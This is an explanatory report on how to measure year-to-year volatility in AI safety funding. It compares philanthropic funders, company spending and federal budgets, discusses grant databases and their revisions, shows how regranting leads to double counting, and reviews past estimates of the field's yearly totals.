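# Measuring year-to-year volatility of AI safety funding

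## What is counted as funding, and what volatility means

AI safety funding is money for work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as losing control of a highly capable system or having one help someone build a weapon. A few wealthy donors supply much of it through foundations and grant funds, and AI companies also fund it by paying their own safety staff. Many programs against other catastrophes depend on government budgets, which Congress largely sets year by year in the United States. This difference matters for planning, because a research group that wants to hire someone for three years needs to know whether next year's money will come, and a planner looking at the whole field needs to know whether total funding will fall.

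Private money may be more volatile than an appropriated budget because it depends on the wishes of a few people. Checking this requires two yearly series that count the same kind of thing, but the figures that funders and agencies publish often count different things.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on November 1, 2026. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Smaller funds serve individuals and new projects. The best known of them, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), typically made grants of $10,000 to $150,000 until it closed in August 2026.

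These sources are less independent than they look when listed separately. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main round, covering $29.0 million of the $63.1 million recommended. Both men also backed the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant process that started in July. A lab with grants from Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons could therefore depend on two fortunes. Funders also give to other funders, so adding up their grants can count the same dollar twice. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, attributes about 40 percent of LTFF's 2022 income to Open Philanthropy. McAleese subtracted those transfers before calculating the field's total.

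Governments pay for some of the work, often with private partners. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million, is backed in part by Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but nobody has published how much each contributed. Companies also pay their own researchers directly, without grants. McAleese guessed that four companies spent $32 million a year this way by multiplying estimated team sizes by salaries and doubling for overhead, but that calculation dates from when Anthropic had 164 employees.

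### From promise to spending

The research group FAR.AI reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had secured that sum during 2025. The sum consisted of commitments, and a commitment is only one stage between a donor's intention to give and a researcher's salary.

Private money usually starts as a pledge, a public statement that a donor intends to give, often without naming a recipient or dates. The German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years, which could mean anywhere from about €7 million to €17 million a year. A commitment is a grant that the funder has approved or announced, whether or not any money has moved. A payment is money that has reached the grantee, who may not spend it until years later.

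The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, shows how far apart these stages can lie. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion without a time frame, and in March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By late September, Manifund notes, citing the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. In December a Chinese news site gave newer figures in 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026): $1 billion approved over eight months, several hundred million paid. Somebody who asks what the foundation gave in 2026 can therefore get answers that differ several times over, all of them correct. (Most of this money is for health and other causes, a separate problem.)

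Funders also don't always pay the money they announce or recommend, and recipients sometimes have to return money they were paid. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the money materialized. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant three days after publishing it because of the recipient's public statements. An earlier small grant to him had already been paid. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, many recipients of grants from its Future Fund had to return what they had received after August 11 of that year. McAleese left the late grants out of his total.

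Federal money also passes through stages defined by law. The President requests an amount. Congress then grants budget authority, which is legal permission for an agency to commit money. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) explains that Congress does not vote on spending levels directly. The Office of Management and Budget apportions the funds, usually by quarter or by project. The agency incurs an obligation when it signs a binding contract or grant, and an outlay follows when it pays. The lag between budget authority and outlays is large even for the government as a whole. Of the new budget authority proposed for fiscal 2027, 22 percent would turn into outlays only in later years.

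An invented grant and an invented appropriation, both of $3 million, make the difference easier to see.

| Private stage | Invented grant | Federal stage | Invented appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | March 2026: a foundation announces $50m for AI safety, with no dates | Request | Spring 2026: the President asks for $4m for fiscal 2027 |
| No legal equivalent | The foundation may set itself an annual budget | Budget authority | January 2027: Congress provides $3m, three months late |
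| Commitment | November 2026: the board approves $3m over three years for one lab | Obligation | August 2027: the agency signs a two-year contract for $2.7m; the other $0.3m lapses on September 30 |
| Payment | $1m each December in 2026, 2027 and 2028 | Outlay | $0.2m in fiscal 2027, $1.3m in 2028, $1.2m in 2029 |
| Spending by the grantee | Salaries and computing, 2027 to 2029 | Spending by the contractor | Salaries and equipment, 2027 to 2029 |

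Suppose an analyst uses the commitment for the private grant and outlays for the federal contract. The private series is then $3 million, zero, zero, and the federal series is $0.2 million, $1.3 million, $1.2 million. Private funding looks far more erratic, even though the lab receives $1 million of the grant every December. Most of the contrast comes from measuring the two sources at different stages. Commitments are closest to obligations, and payments are closest to outlays. Even so, commitments and obligations match only loosely, because an obligation legally binds the government, while SFF could withdraw its recommendation.

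Private funding has no good equivalent of budget authority. Manifund lists Coefficient Giving as allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026, which resembles an appropriation, but the foundation can change its plan at any time.

Appropriated money can also be delayed or canceled. Since 1977, Congress has passed every regular spending bill on time for only three fiscal years, according to the White House account. In the other years, agencies have usually run on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) says typically holds funding at the previous year's level. If Congress and the President can't agree on one, agencies must shut down most operations. Congress can rescind money it has already granted, as it did in 2025 when it canceled $9.4 billion at the President's request. The President may withhold funds for up to 45 days while such a request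 is pending.

### The edge of AI safety

The total also depends on which work is counted. AI safety here means work on severe risks from advanced AI. This is close to McAleese's definition, which leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on the labor market. Within a narrow definition, people can still disagree about whether to count policy work, computer security, defenses against AI-assisted biological weapons, and field-building (training programs, events and career grants that bring people into the area).

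The choice of what to count as AI safety funding matters much more for some funders than for others, and most for university research. McAleese's lower bound for academia's contribution was $220,000 a year, counting only academics tied to effective altruism, the movement behind much of the philanthropic money. His upper bound, which included other academics, was $64 million, nearly 300 times as much.

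Estimates of SFF's AI safety funding for 2025 fall in a narrow range. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts all 89 organizations recommended that year by the work described on their websites. Organizations that clearly worked on AI accounted for $28.2 million. Including every organization that did some AI work raises the total to $30.6 million. Counting SFF's whole $34 million as AI safety would give a figure about a sixth above the midpoint of that range.

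Comparisons between funders are most likely to go wrong over whether biosecurity counts as AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building, and separately reports $65 million for biosecurity. The AI Safety Fund, which pools money from AI companies, supports both kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a project on detecting biological threats alongside one on catching AI agents that scheme against their users.

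Some funding has "AI" in its name, but almost nobody in the field would count it as AI safety funding. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits in 2025. Support for local news was a core theme of that first wave, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Including this one program by mistake would add more to the total than SFF recommended for all causes in the same year. Gifts in kind are hard to value. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years, but that figure depends on whose prices one uses.

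A fixed definition of AI safety funding distorts volatility less than one that changes between years. Adding biosecurity to Coefficient Giving's AI figures raises the 2025 total by nearly a fifth but barely changes the growth from 2024, because both portfolios slightly more than doubled. The SFF analysis mentions earlier grantees that have recently turned mainly to AI. A database that labels organizations once, by their current work, would count their earlier grants as AI funding too and hide some of the growth. Moving work between legal entities has a similar effect. WTOP News reports that OpenAI's nonprofit listed $51 million in expenses in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, the year its for-profit subsidiary appeared. Anyone who read the nonprofit's tax filings as a research budget would see a collapse, when the work had largely moved to the subsidiary.

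### Volatility, growth, uncertainty and surprise

Here, volatility means how widely a total's yearly percentage changes vary around their average. Three hypothetical funders, with amounts in millions of dollars, illustrate what counts as volatility under this definition.

| Funder | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Alternating | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
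| Flat | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The doubling funder's giving changes the most in dollars, but it has growth and no volatility because it rises by the same 100 percent every year. The alternating funder is highly volatile, but if it publishes its schedule in advance, grantees can anticipate the changes and save in the good years. The flat funder has no volatility, but labs can still struggle to plan if each learns only in December whether its own grant will continue. If a database misses a quarter of the flat funder's grants in year 2, it will show funding of 20, 15, 20, 20, and the calculated volatility will include a swing that never happened.

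Coefficient Giving currently looks most like the doubling funder. Its commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. The direction of these changes was not much of a surprise, because Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* had already announced the aim to "significantly scale our funding again" in 2026, but "significantly" is too vague for a grantee to budget with.

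LTFF gave roughly $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025. The drop is probably real, because the fund's public database and its own payout chart agree on the 2025 figure to the dollar. They disagree about 2026. The database showed $0.3 million, then $0.69 million two weeks later after someone added seven back-dated grants, while the chart showed $1.52 million. Funding therefore fell from 2025 to 2026 according to the database but rose according to the chart, so a volatility figure that includes 2026 would partly reflect differences in record-keeping.

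Estimates in the data add to the uncertainty. *Announcing Trace*, the launch post for Manifund's grant database, explains that the database includes rough estimates, marked as such, where funders publish nothing. For one such funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the database lists $15 million for 2025 and $25 million for 2026, mostly as lump sums. The 67 percent rise is therefore the difference between two estimates. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of the database's cause labels and may have gotten some wrong.

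Unpredictability depends on what people expected, so measuring it requires a forecast as well as a total. For its main round in 2026, SFF estimated $14 million to $28 million and recommended $63.1 million. One track, which it had expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million, reached $31.2 million. The increase was good for grantees, but an organization that had relied on the estimate would have planned for the wrong amount. It also couldn't have predicted the increase from the fund's earlier totals, which had stayed between $33 million and $41 million for three years.

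Funding can also be delayed in ways that yearly totals may not show. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, was due to decide on two AI safety calls for proposals in the summer of 2026 but had announced no winners by November 1. A university lab can face a similar delay when it is waiting for a federal grant under a continuing resolution. Even if the grant program ends the year with the same budget as last year, the lab will have spent the autumn unable to promise anyone a job.

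## Grant databases: what they record and how the figures change

AI safety has no official register of grants, so anyone who wants a yearly total has to assemble it from funders' lists, tax returns and volunteer compilations. A typical entry gives the funder, recipient, amount, date and a brief description of the purpose. The date can refer to a decision, an announcement or a batch of payments, depending on who wrote the entry.

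Missing grants distort a volatility estimate when the missing share changes from year to year. A database that missed a tenth of a funder's money every year would still give the right percentage changes. In practice, the gaps are largest for recent months, and the same database can be complete for one year and far from complete for another.

### Lists the funders publish

Coefficient Giving keeps a separate public database for each of its funds. Manifund uses two of them to estimate the foundation's AI safety grants. On November 1, 2026, the database for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025, and the one for the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund listed 43 worth $85.0 million.

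Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* describes how the foundation lists its grants. The foundation typically publishes an entry within a few months of making a grant, but sometimes waits for the grantee to announce it first. In rare cases it leaves a grant out because publicity could endanger the grantee or undermine the work. It groups some similar grants into one entry and may also list contracts, so the number of entries only approximates the number of grants.

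The date listed for a grant is the award date. *Effective Altruism Funds*, a record from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, lists a $5.03 million grant with the award date "12/2023". Its other fields give the organization, amount and purpose, so the record doesn't show when the money was paid.

The second fund mixes AI safety grants with other work. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, it pays for field-building, career transitions, the effective altruism movement and academic research on catastrophic risks. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, a copy of a Coefficient record from January 2025, shows about $1.04 million for a program that trains engineers to work on AI alignment, listed under capacity building for global catastrophic risks. An analyst who counts only the main AI fund misses that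 grant, but adding the whole second fund brings in general support for effective altruism groups.

Investments are even harder to classify. The older Open Philanthropy database covered impact investments as well as grants. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that by default it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and will donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reports that, according to the charity, Coefficient expects to have made hundreds of millions of dollars of such investments by the end of 2027. A database that classified them by the charity receiving the shares would count funding for AI companies as malaria funding.

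The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes recommendations, and most of the money hasn't moved when it announces them. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the total at $34.33 million. SFF had already distributed $6.15 million through Speculation Grants, quick grants made ahead of the main round, and another $18.42 million was awaiting payment. Almost all of the remaining $9.8 million consisted of matching pledges, a scheme new that year in which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. SFF recommended $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including a $1.392 million matching pledge. If the institute raised nothing elsewhere, it would keep its $215,000 Speculation Grant and get no more, but a database of recommendations would still show $1.6 million.

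The total for a round also depends on which grants are counted. For the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) gave three totals. Its own process recommended $9.16 million. Adding Lightspeed Grants, a separate process whose largest funder was also Tallinn, brought the total to $18.78 million. Earlier grants that exceeded the recommendations, including one Tallinn had made on his own to a research group at MIT, brought it to $21.29 million. If an analyst used one kind of total for 2023 and another for 2024, part of the apparent change in funding would come from the switch.

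The EA Funds database covers the LTFF and its sister funds. According to the launch post, *EA Funds has a public grants database*, it includes only public grants and lists the fund, grantee, project summary and payout amount for each. EA Funds hoped to add grants soon after paying them, but on November 1, 2026, the database still stopped at the second quarter. It also lacks some older grants. Manifund found 700 LTFF grants worth $30.6 million in the database, compared with 823 worth $35.5 million in EA Funds' own payout chart, so about a seventh of the money is missing.

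The database and the chart agree on 2025 and differ by about $0.8 million for 2026, so roughly $4.1 million of the missing $4.9 million must be from 2024 and earlier. Requests for privacy probably explain some of it. In the LTFF's report on January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 52 grantees who had asked for no public report. Their grants totaled $1.41 million, more than a tenth of the $12.16 million the fund paid out in the period (it had recommended $13.0 million). *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues) reports 13 more such grantees over the following eleven months, with grants totaling about $0.53 million. Even if the database left out all these grants, they would account for less than half of the gap.

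LTFF dates need care too, because the fund used to report grants in batches. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) gives April 2, 2021, as the payout date for 27 grants worth $1.65 million that the fund had made since the previous November. The LTFF spent only $1.4 million in 2020, so moving even part of this batch back into 2020 would noticeably change the growth rate.

### Records from outside the funders

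For the FTX Future Fund, Manifund relies on an archived copy of the fund's website, which can't show which grants the fund never paid or which ones recipients had to return after the bankruptcy. The analyst has to decide whether the 2022 total should include everything the fund promised or only what grantees kept, and that choice affects both the rise into 2022 and the fall afterwards.

US nonprofits report their grants each year to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 990, or on Form 990-PF if they are private foundations. Form 990-PF separates grants paid during the year from grants approved for later payment, so researchers can use it to track yearly payments even when a funder's own list shows only awards. The figures cover each organization's tax year, which may differ from the calendar year, and donors who give in their own names don't file either form.

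Tax returns are also slow to appear. According to *The Dataset*, a page on the foundation search site Grantmakers.io, grants newly visible there were probably made 9 to 18 months earlier, or more. A funder's own page isn't necessarily much faster. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its 2025 grants in July 2026.

The Donations List Website, compiled by Vipul Naik, is an older attempt to collect donation records from many sources. Manifund uses some of its data and, at Naik's request, warns that the data is preliminary and not completely vetted. The site is most useful for finding old grants, which an analyst can then check against the funder's own page.

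Trace, Manifund's database, draws on all of the sources above. At its launch in August 2026, it listed $2.8 billion in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders, according to *Announcing Trace*. By November 1, about three months later, the total had grown by a quarter to $3.5 billion, in over 4,900 grants from more than 800 funders. New grants and newly found old ones both raise the total, so its growth is a poor measure of the field's growth.

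In late August Manifund listed 25 sources for Trace, two of them still planned. Besides those already described, they include Tallinn's own list of donations, pages from Longview Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation, grants by the UK AI Security Institute, and disclosures by recipients. Scripts regularly refresh most of the sources. Anyone can download the records or submit a correction, which makes Trace the easiest place to start a yearly series.

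Several of these sources can describe the same gift. SFF's recommendations overlap with Tallinn's list, and the Future of Life Institute's grants come from both its website and its tax returns. Recipients also announce grants themselves. Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, announced on November 1 that funders on Lightcone Commons had decided to grant it $275,000. At the time, Manifund could find no published results for the round. Once the official list appears, someone will have to recognize that both records describe the same grant.

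Trace also contains many grants for other causes, such as animal welfare, because the data from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds included them. An AI safety total therefore depends on the cause tags, most of which were assigned by AI. Mistakes on small grants will hardly affect the total, but a wrong tag on a $50 million grant could substantially change a year's total, so it makes sense to check the largest grants by hand.

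Trace's lump estimates for funders that publish no grants are hard to check. Trace puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's lifetime giving at $47 million but itemizes only 9 percent of that. The fund says only that it has raised more than $30 million, so the estimate could be right. It is safest to calculate field totals both with and without such entries.

A compilation can also fall behind its sources without any visible sign. When the *EA Grants Database*, a similar site, launched, a commenter found that it listed no Coefficient grants after September, although one of the foundation's own fund pages already showed newer ones. The developer fixed the gap, but until then Coefficient's giving would have appeared to stop in September to anyone who hadn't checked that page.

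### Past years keep changing

Totals for 2025 were still changing in the autumn of 2026. In the two weeks to October 1, Coefficient's 2025 figure for the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Manifund infers that Coefficient changes the dates or categories of existing grants as well as adding new ones.

Revising one year's total changes two growth rates. Suppose the fund gave $80 million in 2024 and $97 million in 2026 (both figures are invented). If the 2025 total is $97 million, funding rises 21 percent in 2025 and stays flat in 2026. If the 2025 total is $85 million, funding rises 6 percent and then 14 percent. The second series looks steadier, although grantees received the same amounts in both cases.

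Changes can also come much later. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* reproduces Coefficient's record of a $3.4 million grant from November 2023, with a note that the foundation updated the amount in August 2025, 21 months after the award. Anyone who had waited a year before collecting the figure would still have missed the update.

SFF's main round for 2026 also shrank, from $64.58 million when it was announced on September 30 to $63.13 million two weeks later. The list no longer shows the recommendation that SFF withdrew in October. The year's total will probably rise again, because three smaller rounds worth an estimated $6 million to $12 million were still pending in November. Little of that money is likely to count as AI safety funding, since their themes are climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

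The latest year is the least complete. Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, more than its two funds together had listed for the whole year by November 1. On that date, its main AI fund listed $240.6 million for 2026, a quarter less than for all of 2025, which on its own would suggest a flat year or a modest decline.

Manifund identified three of the missing grants, all of which the foundation had announced. They are $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization; more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research; and $10 million to an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. Together they come to about as much as everything the main AI fund lists for 2026. Most of the gap may be ordinary delay, since the foundation allows itself a few months. But when giving is growing fast, the same delay leaves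 out more money each year, and the database can show a decline even though giving has increased.

It is less clear that much is missing for 2025. Coefficient reports $351 million for that year, including field-building, which is $26.7 million more than its main AI fund lists for all purposes. Manifund infers from this that the database understates Coefficient's AI giving. However, some field-building grants belong to the second fund, and the two funds together list $409.3 million, so there may be no shortfall. The shortfall could also be larger than $26.7 million, because the main fund probably includes policy grants not counted in the $351 million. Determining which is true would require a list of the grants behind the $351 million.

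Analysts can save a dated copy of each database and compare it with a later one. The size of any change in the 2024 and 2025 totals gives a rough idea of how much the newest figures could still change. A 2026 total for Coefficient taken before the spring of 2027 would almost certainly be too low.

### When one fund pays another

Adding databases together creates the opposite error, overcounting, because some grants go to other grantmakers. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, recommended $7.78 million over two years to EA Funds, for regranting by the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community. A separate Open Philanthropy record covers another $3.15 million, and the December 2023 grant of $5.03 million also went to EA Funds. When the LTFF grants its share to researchers, the EA Funds database records the money again. Including the Good Ventures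 list as well would count some of it three times.

These transfers were large for a fund of the LTFF's size. According to the 2023 post *EA Funds organisational update*, Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial part of both funds' budgets over the previous year and covered all of EA Funds' operating costs. It also agreed to match $3.5 million in donations to the LTFF, and other donors had used up the offer by December 21, 2023. SFF's list for the second half of 2023 includes a further $564,000 for the LTFF, plus $197,659 through Lightspeed Grants.

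The rule that removes double counting is to count money when it leaves the last grantmaker in the chain:

**Total = all grants by all funders − transfers between those funders for regranting**

Money for the receiving fund's own staff and offices stays in the total, because the fund spends it rather than regranting it. Open Philanthropy describes the $5.03 million as partly for operating expenses and partly for regranting through both funds, but doesn't say how it was split. An analyst therefore has to either estimate the LTFF's share, or subtract all the regranting money and add back only the regrants that count as AI safety.

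Suppose a foundation gives a small fund $5 million, with $1 million for staff and $4 million for regranting. The fund raises another $2 million from the public and makes $6 million in grants. Adding the foundation's and the fund's grant lists gives $11 million. Subtracting the $4 million for regranting, which is counted in both lists, leaves $7 million, the amount the foundation and the public put in.

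The correction also affects volatility. If the small fund makes half its grants in the first year and half in the second, simple addition gives $8 million and then $3 million, a fall of 63 percent. Under the rule, the totals are $4 million and $3 million, a fall of 25 percent.

In 2025, Coefficient gave $25.6 million in general support over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants at scale in 2026. BlueDot has since made about $9.1 million in grants, nearly all in 2026. Including both amounts in full would count some of the same dollars in 2025 and again in 2026. The size of the overlap is unclear because BlueDot has other donors and the general support grant has no stated amount for regranting.

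The rule works only if the last grantmaker's records are complete. The EA Funds database is incomplete, so subtracting the transfers would remove some money that never reappears as grants. The payout chart is therefore the better source for LTFF totals. If a regranting fund publishes no usable grant records, it is safer to keep the original transfer and leave out the fund's own grants.

### The sources side by side

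| Source | What the date means | Delay | Coverage | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's fund pages | Award date | Usually a few months | Most grants by the largest funder, with a few withheld | Amounts, dates and categories change later, and very large recent grants can be missing |
| SFF's recommendation pages | The round in which SFF recommended the grant | In 2026, five months after applications closed | Most recommendations, including earlier Speculation Grants | Totals include conditional pledges, and withdrawn recommendations disappear |
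| EA Funds database | Payout date or quarter, sometimes for a batch of grants | Several months in 2026 | About 86 percent of the LTFF's lifetime dollars | The missing share differs from year to year |
| Archived FTX Future Fund list | As the fund gave it before its collapse in 2022 | None, since the list is frozen | What the fund chose to publish | No record of unpaid or returned grants |
| Form 990 and 990-PF | The filer's tax year | 9 to 18 months or more | US nonprofits, but not individual donors | Too late for recent years |
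| Donations List Website | Depends on the original source | Varies | Many donors, mostly useful for older grants | Preliminary and not fully vetted |
| Trace | Depends on the original source | The source's delay plus the time to the next update | More than 800 funders | Mixes kinds of date, relies on AI-assigned tags and includes lump estimates |

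## Estimates of the field's yearly total

No database covers every funder, so several people have estimated total AI safety funding for individual years. Their estimates range from about $9 million for 2017 to more than $500 million for 2025. Funding clearly grew over those years, but part of the rise comes from differences in which funders and kinds of work each person counted.

### Early estimates

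McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* summarizes three early estimates. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated how AI safety funding had changed since 2014 and put total spending for 2017 at about $9 million. In 2020 the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that the effective altruism movement had spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million.

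These figures show roughly how small the field was, but not how fast it grew. The $9 million figure was meant to cover all spending and the $40 million figure only the effective altruism movement's, so the apparent fourfold rise in two years doesn't compare like with like. The change from $40 million to Ord's range could be anything from a 75 percent fall to a 25 percent rise. The 2017 and 2020 figures were also published during the years they describe, so they must be partly projections.

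### McAleese's count of grants

McAleese estimated the field's yearly totals for 2014 to 2024 by adding up grants from the databases of the major AI safety funds. He left out small funds, academic grants, most individual donors and companies' spending on their own staff, and he warns that the totals are probably too low. His rough estimates for companies, universities and individual donors come to about $45 million for 2023.

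The chart includes some large cryptocurrency gifts, such as $15 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but leaves out one worth $665 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. That gift was about twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety since 2017 ($336 million). Including it would make the 2021 total far larger than any other year's.

Even without that gift, a few large grants can change the total a lot. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, but its median was about $257,000. Its $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 equaled about a quarter of its total AI safety spending in 2023.

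The post charts the yearly totals and links to a spreadsheet with the numbers. Its text and comments also give figures for the main funds in 2023 and 2024. For 2023, McAleese lists about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from the LTFF. For 2024, he lists $63.6 million, $13.2 million and $4 million. Together, the three funds gave about $80 million in 2023 and $81 million in 2024, which suggests that funding was almost unchanged.

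That steadiness is probably an accident of how McAleese counted SFF. His figures show SFF's AI safety giving falling by more than half, while SFF's own chart, which covers all causes, shows its total rising from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024. He started from a 2024 total of $19.86 million, less than half the chart's figure, so he probably counted one grant round and missed money that SFF organized in other ways. His 2023 figure, by contrast, included Lightspeed Grants. With SFF's own totals for both years, the three funds' giving rises 30 percent, from $83 million to $109 million.

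The post also gives an average annual increase of about $13 million. McAleese's total for 2024, including several smaller sources, is $111.2 million. Even if funding had started from zero in 2014, it would have needed to grow by an average of only about $11 million a year to reach that total. The $13 million figure may predate the 2024 update, or it may be the slope of a fitted trend line.

### A decline that disappeared

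Jacco Rubens's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) updated a 2022 compilation that covered the whole effective altruism movement, including global health and animal welfare. Rubens combined grant databases from EA Funds, Open Philanthropy, SFF and the global health charity evaluator GiveWell with summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators, removed duplicates, and converted everything to 2025 dollars. Because 2025 wasn't over, Rubens judged how complete each database was and scaled up its figures for that year. GiveWell's looked complete through June, for example, so Rubens doubled its total for the first half of the year.

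The first version showed funding falling steadily since 2022, and readers quickly found problems with it. One pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, $155 million more than Rubens had estimated by doubling. Another noted that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. A third cited Luke Moore and Sjir Hoeijmakers's comparison of 2023 and 2024, which included more funders and found an increase.

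Rubens then raised Open Philanthropy's figures for 2024 and 2025 to allow for unpublished grants, replaced the GiveWell estimate, and added two philanthropic advisers, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. These changes removed the overall decline, and Rubens withdrew the conclusion. Rubens acknowledged that the last two years of the new chart include money that the earlier years leave out. Some of the increase after 2023 therefore comes from the correction.

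Readers also disagreed about which causes had lost funding. One thought the decline came entirely from global health. Another calculated from the original data that "longtermist" funding, which covers AI and biosecurity, had fallen 13 percent between 2022 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for global health. When a reader asked for a breakdown, Rubens looked only at Open Philanthropy's grants and found that funding had risen for AI and stayed about the same for other longtermist work. A fall in the longtermist category is therefore weak evidence that AI safety funding fell.

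A more basic objection was that the chart covers only funders closely tied to the movement. The reader who raised it suspected that other grantmakers might supply most of the relevant charities' money, and suggested adding up what the charities receive instead. The person who compiled the 2022 data replied that getting those figures for nearly all the relevant charities had proved much harder than expected. For AI safety, adding up what recipients receive would include gifts from donors who publish nothing, as long as the recipients disclosed their income.

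Another mismatch is that Rubens uses 2025 dollars, while the other estimates here don't adjust for inflation. If prices rise 3 percent a year, a funder that gives $40 million every year appears to cut its giving by about 3 percent a year in Rubens's series but not in the others. Rubens now directs readers to a newer compilation, the *EA Grants Database*, which its developer updates with a script.

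### Manifund's figures for 2025 and 2026

Manifund lists what each funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026, but publishes no total for the field. The columns add up to about $566 million from eight funders in 2025 and $1.85 billion from thirteen in 2026. Some money appears twice, for instance when the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives through Manifund, although Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture much.

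The two columns cover somewhat different things. Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, has no figure for 2025 and $100 million for 2026. It had raised and distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so some of the apparent increase is probably older giving that the 2025 column omits. The figure for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is a plan to give "up to" $100 million across all its areas, including animal welfare.

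Manifund's expectations for 2026 also changed considerably within a few months. In the summer, it expected $30 million from SFF, $20 million from Lightcone Commons and $350 million from Longview. By November, the figures were $64 million, $45 million and $200 million. Neither figure for Longview is a record of what Longview actually gave in 2026. Manifund got the first by doubling $177 million, the rise in a running total on Longview's website between year-end and June. The second was a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

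### The totals side by side

The table below gives the totals in millions of dollars, unadjusted for inflation. The totals for 2023, 2025 and 2026 are sums of the funders' separate figures.

| Year or funder | Total | Source | What it counts | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Bars only | McAleese | Grants by major AI safety funds | Yes |
| 2017 | 9 | Centre for Effective Altruism | All AI safety spending | Published during the year |
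| 2018 | Bar only | McAleese | Grants by major funds | Yes |
| 2019 | 40 | 80,000 Hours | Spending by the effective altruism movement | Yes |
| 2020 | 10–50 | Ord | Spending on reducing AI risk | Published during the year |
| 2021 | Bar only | McAleese | Major funds and some cryptocurrency gifts, without the $665m one | Yes |
| 2022 | Bar only | McAleese | Major funds, with FTX grants only to August | Yes, apart from FTX |
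| 2023 | 80 | McAleese | Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF | Yes, for these three |
| 2024 | 111 | McAleese | The same three, plus government, company and smaller sources | Probably missing late grants |
| 2025 | 566 | Manifund | Eight funders, with some overlap | No figure for two funders |
| 2026 | 1,852 | Manifund | Thirteen funders, with some overlap | No, mostly forecasts |
| Coefficient Giving, own count | 168 (2024), 351 (2025), over 1,000 (2026) | Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | 2026 is a forecast |
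| Coefficient Giving, fund pages | 409 (2025) | Manifund | All listed grants from two funds | Still changing |
| SFF | 33 (2023), 41 (2024), 35 (2025), 64 (2026) | SFF's chart, via Manifund | All causes | 2026 is incomplete |
| LTFF | 5–6 a year to 2024, 1.2 (2025) | Manifund | All the fund's grants | Yes |

### Why the estimates can't be joined

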